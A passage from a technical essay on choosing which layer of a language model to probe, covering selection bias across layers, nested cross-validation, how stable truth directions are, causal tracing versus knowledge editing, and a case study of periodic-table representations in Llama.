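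For feature extraction, the usual advice is to avoid the last layer. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) supports this for probes that detect social bias in GPT-2 Small and BERT. The last layer was never the best in eight comparisons, and layer 1 or 2 was the best in five. The last layer's failure to win is weak evidence, because if all 12 layers were equally good, it would still win none of eight independent comparisons about half the time. The size of the gain from using an earlier layer, up to 6 AUC points, is better evidence.

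A study may need different layers for different purposes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one layer to detect a behaviour and separately chosen layers to change it.

### Five ways to choose

The most common method is to train a probe on every layer and keep the one with the best held-out accuracy. This finds the layer where a property is easiest to decode, which is useful only if the score measures the right thing. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) properly chose its layer on a development set and reported results on a separate test set. It concludes that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model encodes rare facts with 84% separability but answers only 54% of questions about them correctly. However, the 84% is the average probability that the probe gave to right answers, so a probe that gave every answer 84%, right or wrong, would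 get the same result. The paper compares ranks across conditions instead of the raw percentages, but the ranks come from the same averages.

A cheaper method needs no probe. It compares how far apart the classes are with how much the vectors vary within each class:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sum_c p_c\,\|\mu_c - \mu\|^2}{\sum_c p_c\;\mathbb{E}_{h \in c}\|h - \mu_c\|^2}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of examples in class $c$, $\mu_c$ is the class average and $\mu$ is the overall average. The ratio weights every direction equally, so unrelated content lowers it even if a probe could ignore that content. The layer-40 vector in the earlier example of an outweighed signal was $(s + 2z,\; z)$. Its ratio is $1/5$, although a new linear probe identifies the spider's class perfectly.

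Patching identifies the layers where changing the vector changes the output, so it is the natural choice for claims about what information the model uses. Each result applies only to one token position and one step of the computation. In Anthropic's arithmetic experiment, for instance, the best layer for replacing 21 did not work for replacing 42.

Fixing a band in advance, such as Odonnat and colleagues' 60% of depth, avoids searching across layers, but the property may peak elsewhere. Joining all the layers also avoids the choice. This revealed the RRXOR belief states, which no single layer had shown, but it can't show at what depth a structure forms.

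Whichever method researchers use to choose a layer, it helps to publish the results for every layer, because a sharp peak at one layer and a plateau across twenty support different conclusions.

### What the best of 80 layers owes to chance

Suppose a model has 80 layers and a researcher tests one probe per layer on 100 items, half of them true and half false. None of the probes has learned anything, and their errors are independent. Each has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of

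$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 5\%$$

The largest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected accuracy of the best probe is

$$50\% + 2.43 \times 5\% \approx 62\%$$

In about nine out of ten such searches, at least one of the 80 probes scores 60% or more. A single probe chosen in advance would reach 62% by luck only about 1% of the time, so a researcher who found a probe with that score and didn't account for the other 79 would mistakenly report it as significant.

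Real layers are not independent. Neighbouring vectors share most of their content, so their probes tend to get the same items wrong. If every pair of scores has the same correlation $\rho$, the expected best becomes

$$50\% + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\times 12.1\%$$

which is 58.6% for a correlation of 0.5 and 53.8% for 0.9. More test items also help. With 10,000 items, even 80 independent probes would have an expected best of only 51.2%.

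The measured bias from choosing the best layer is often small. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), choosing the best of twelve layers on the test data raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) found that the top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 on its measure in every model tested, so the choice among them hardly mattered.

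The bias can be much larger elsewhere. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed networks trained on recordings of brain activity. They compared the best test score at any stage $s$ with the test score at the stage that had done best on validation data:

$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}, \qquad \hat{s} = \arg\max_s M_s^{\text{val}}$$

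The difference averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, the choice of method changed whether an earlier stage beat the output. Not all of this difference is bias, because the stage chosen using the validation data may really have been worse. Jeon and colleagues also ran the same probes on untrained copies of the networks. In one case the untrained copy had the same early peak, so training can't have produced it.

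A nested split removes the selection bias. The researcher sets aside some test items, chooses the layer by cross-validation on the remaining ones, retrains the probe at that layer, and scores it once on the test items. Because those items weren't used to choose the layer, their random errors don't bias the chosen layer's score, and with the 80 probes that learned nothing, the expected score would again be 50%. Repeating the procedure with different test items gives a steadier estimate.

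Di Cicco repeated the layer selection 50 times and chose layer 30 16 times, layer 29 13 times and layer 33 8 times, with the other 13 choices spread over five layers. The AUC of 0.881 therefore describes the whole procedure, not layer 30. Di Cicco suggests that the signal declines after layer 30 because the final layers turn to next-token prediction, but the cross-validated AUC fell only from 0.878 to 0.873. The study also covered only the last eight of 36 layers. Layer 29, the second most frequent choice, was the earliest layer tested, so the real peak could be earlier still.

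A nested split guards against bias only from the choices made inside it. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the inner search varied the number of dimensions the probe used, but not the layer. The paper reports that nesting barely changed its AUCs and concludes that they are unbiased, but this comparison does not rule out bias from choosing the layer.

If there are too few examples for a nested split, the researcher can repeatedly shuffle the labels, rerun the entire search over layers, and record the best score each time. The best score with the real labels should beat nearly all of these. This comparison automatically accounts for the correlation between layers.

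### Truth directions across layers

Even an unbiased choice of layer may suit only one kind of statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four models to separate true statements from false ones. They call the direction a probe learns a truth direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes for simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4. Probes for arithmetic, and for counting how many of five cities are in a given country, became accurate only at much later layers. The variance ratio also peaked at different layers for different tasks.

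When Poulis and colleagues tested the city probes from layers 4 to 10 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUC was close to 0. The probes ranked false statements above true ones almost every time, so they were not detecting truth. They would do this if they detected only whether the city and the country belong together. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

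Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along two directions across layers: one whose meaning reverses under negation, and a general one whose meaning doesn't. The reversing direction accounted for about 38% at layer 7, and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had analysed layer 12 in 2024 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional space. The newer measurements suggest that layer 12 is partway through a transition from the reversing direction to the general one.

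Choosing a later layer doesn't guarantee a general truth direction either. At layer 25, a probe trained on counting over two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model's vectors therefore contained usable information about the longer lists, but mostly not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones. With two cities, the model can check both without counting. The harder statements were also longer, so difficulty wasn't the only difference. The study didn't compare the probes with the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether the models used any of these directions.

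Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, found a related difference in how easily a probe could predict the correct option before the model answered. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe at the best layer beat always guessing the most common answer by 69 percentage points on science questions and by 11 on maths questions. The maths figure is worth checking for selection bias because it is a maximum over layers. The science and maths questions originally had different prompts, but the difference remained when Wang and colleagues used the same prompt for both.

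### Stability across wording, context and task

The prompt can change a truth direction as much as depth does. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple facts, negations and pairs of facts, the truth directions with this added text were nearly perpendicular to those without it. Differently worded instructions gave similar directions, so whether the prompt asked for a judgement mattered most.

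Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied the effect of adding a relevant passage, such as a fact-checking article. They instructed four models to support or refute each claim and took the difference between the vectors for the true and the false response. With $v_c$ for this difference in the presence of the passage and $v_n$ for the difference without it, they computed

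$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_c \cdot v_n}{\|v_c\|\,\|v_n\|}\right), \qquad m = \frac{\|v_c\|^2}{\|v_n\|^2}$$

In early layers the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. The angle between them was smallest around layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller ones, but it never reached zero. After that it usually levelled off, though in three of the models it grew again when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. The context also tended to lengthen the vector, most in the middle layers.

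Random text served as a control. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradictory passages rotated the vector about 22 degrees more than strings of random characters did. In the smaller models, relevant passages often rotated it no more than random ones did, and differed from them mainly in their effect on its length.

These measurements may have little to do with truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a claim would reverse both $v_c$ and $v_n$ but leave $\theta$ and $m$ unchanged. So $\theta$ and $m$ measure how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a claim, regardless of which response is correct. A better test would first average the vectors over many true responses and many false ones. If half the claims are true, the effect of the instruction to support or refute then cancels out.

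With vectors averaged in this way, the angle and the length together predict how well an old probe will work in a new context. The signal along the old direction changes by a factor of

$$\sqrt{m}\,\cos\theta$$

Suppose the context rotates the vector by 60 degrees and lengthens it by 20%, so that $m = 1.44$. The old direction carries $1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ of its former signal. If the other content varies equally in all directions and the researcher resets the threshold, the accuracy of a 98% accurate probe drops to $\Phi(2 \times 0.6) \approx 88\%$. If the rotation exceeds 90 degrees, the probe is wrong more often than it is right.

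A claim that a truth signal is stable at some layer should survive three changes, with the layer fixed beforehand:

| What to vary | How | What counts as stable |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Train on one template and test on others; change the final token separately | Accuracy holds, and the averaged vectors point the same way |
| Context | Add relevant, contradictory and random passages of equal length | Random text changes little, and the old probe still works with relevant text |
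| Task | Test on negations, combinations and harder questions | The old probe does nearly as well as one trained on the new task |

A probe's failure at one layer doesn't mean that the model no longer represents what is true. The researcher should first check whether a new probe works at that layer, or whether the original kind works at another.

### Tracing a fact, changing it and removing it

Editing methods change a fact by altering a model's weights, so it seemed obvious to edit the layer where the fact is stored. Researchers located that layer by causal tracing, a form of patching. They add noise to the subject's stored entries so that the model forgets, for example, that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Then they restore the original vectors at a few layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

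$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the tracing effect with the success of edits to 652 facts in GPT-J. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit.

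This result is partly due to ROME's high average success, which was above 96% at every tested layer except the last and left little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding held for three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact, where tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing finds where the model carries the information during a run, while an edit at another layer can override that information before or after it gets there.

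Later work mostly supports testing the edit itself. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose their layers by measuring edits. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best layer. If so, one careful search would be enough for many edits. Tracing is still used, for example in *Moir* (2026), and it is a reasonable starting point. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing Gemma 3 at the traced layers worked better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures, though by less than half a point on three of them.

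Checking that a fact has been erased requires more than checking the model's output. Hase and colleagues' erasure edits lower the probability of the right answer, so they show only that the model no longer outputs it. The middle layers might still form the answer, as they do in the "arachnid" case. A stricter check would run probes on every layer, trained on facts that nobody tried to remove, because a probe trained on the removed facts could learn them from its labels. If the erasure worked, the probe results for the removed facts should resemble those for facts the model never learned. The researcher should also reword the questions, offer multiple-choice options, and pose questions that need the fact as an intermediate step. Passing all of these tests would still show only that these probes and questions did not detect the fact.

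### The periodic table, step by step

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, studied how Llama models represent the first 50 chemical elements. They used prompts such as "The atomic number of Mg is", in 11 wordings, and collected the last token's vector at each layer. Their study illustrates the whole procedure well because it combines probes, a lens and an intervention, and reports structure that fades in the late layers.

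They chose the periodic table because they were confident that the models knew it. They therefore assumed that the models would reliably state its facts, and tested only how the models lay out those facts internally.

Linear probes predicted properties such as an element's atomic number and group (its column in the table) well from the middle layers. Lei and Cooper used five-fold cross-validation, but they don't say whether they kept all 11 prompts about an element in the same fold. If they didn't, the training data contained similar vectors for the same element for nearly every test vector. A probe could then have learned to map vectors for magnesium to magnesium's group, even if the model didn't represent groups at all. Leaving out whole elements would test this, as would a control task that assigns each element a random group.

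The logit lens ranked the answer "12" among the top 50 words only in later layers. Lei and Cooper conclude that the middle layers hold the fact before they express it in words. A lens that misreads middle-layer coordinates would give the same result, and Lei and Cooper didn't try another lens.

The late decline appeared in two comparisons. An element's group was as easy to decode from prompts about atomic number as from prompts about the group until the later layers, where it became much harder to decode from the atomic number prompts. Decoding also got worse in the later layers when the prompt was a question, since the next word is then usually something like "The" instead of a number. We would expect both results if the last layers mainly keep information that helps predict the next token. Lei and Cooper describe the model as discarding the information, but linear probes can't rule out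 a nonlinear recoding or interference from other content, even when retrained at each layer.

To test whether the model uses this structure, they fitted a linear map between the elements' vectors at layer 20 of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B and various geometric shapes. In the spiral, an element's height is its atomic number $r$ and its angle is $2\pi g/18$, where $g$ is its group. They then built a vector for each element from its place in the shape and the vectors of the other elements, inserted it into a run, and had the model state the atomic number.

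| Shape | Answers within 2 of the right number | $R^2$ of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral that widens with atomic number | 72% | 0.82 |
| Spiral of constant width | 70% | 0.76 |
| Grid of atomic number, group and period | 48% | 0.81 |
| Straight line | 38% | 0.89 |
| Constant spiral with shuffled angles | 20% | 0.64 |
| Line with shuffled atomic numbers | 10% | 0.01 |
| Widening spiral, with prompts about plain numbers | 48% | −0.49 |

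The later layers could evidently turn a vector built from the spiral into roughly the right number, and shuffling the angles spoiled the result. This is causal evidence, which is more than most probing studies offer. But the case for a spiral over a line depends on the measure, because the line has the highest $R^2$. Part of the widening spiral's success may also come from how the model represents numbers in general. In the last row, where the prompts never mentioned elements, that spiral put more answers within 2 of the right number than the line did for elements.

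The intervention also tested a different claim from the one about fading structure. It showed that the model can use an inserted vector to state an atomic number, but it didn't test whether the model uses an element's group when the prompt asks only for its atomic number. One could test this by changing only the group part of the vector and then asking about the element's group, chemical behaviour and atomic number. The study didn't cover cases where a model has the right answer internally but doesn't output it, because it set out to exclude facts the models might get wrong.

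Lei and Cooper used the intervention's own results to choose layer 20 for the comparison of shapes. They inserted vectors at each layer using the widening spiral, and saw the error level off by layer 20 and rise sharply after layer 30. This choice favours the widening spiral, since another shape might have done better at another layer. Choosing the layer separately for each shape on half of the elements, and scoring on the other half, would remove the advantage. Layer 20 is also only a quarter of the way up the model, while their pictures of elements clustering by group in the middle of the model come from layer 50. After layer 30, the model had started to answer with words that weren't numbers, and each of those counted as the largest possible error, so the rise in error doesn't show that the geometry disappears there.

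The probes pooled 11 wordings, but the comparison of shapes used only one prompt for the elements. Nobody has checked whether a spiral fitted to one wording also fits another, or whether it still fits when a passage gives an element the wrong atomic number.
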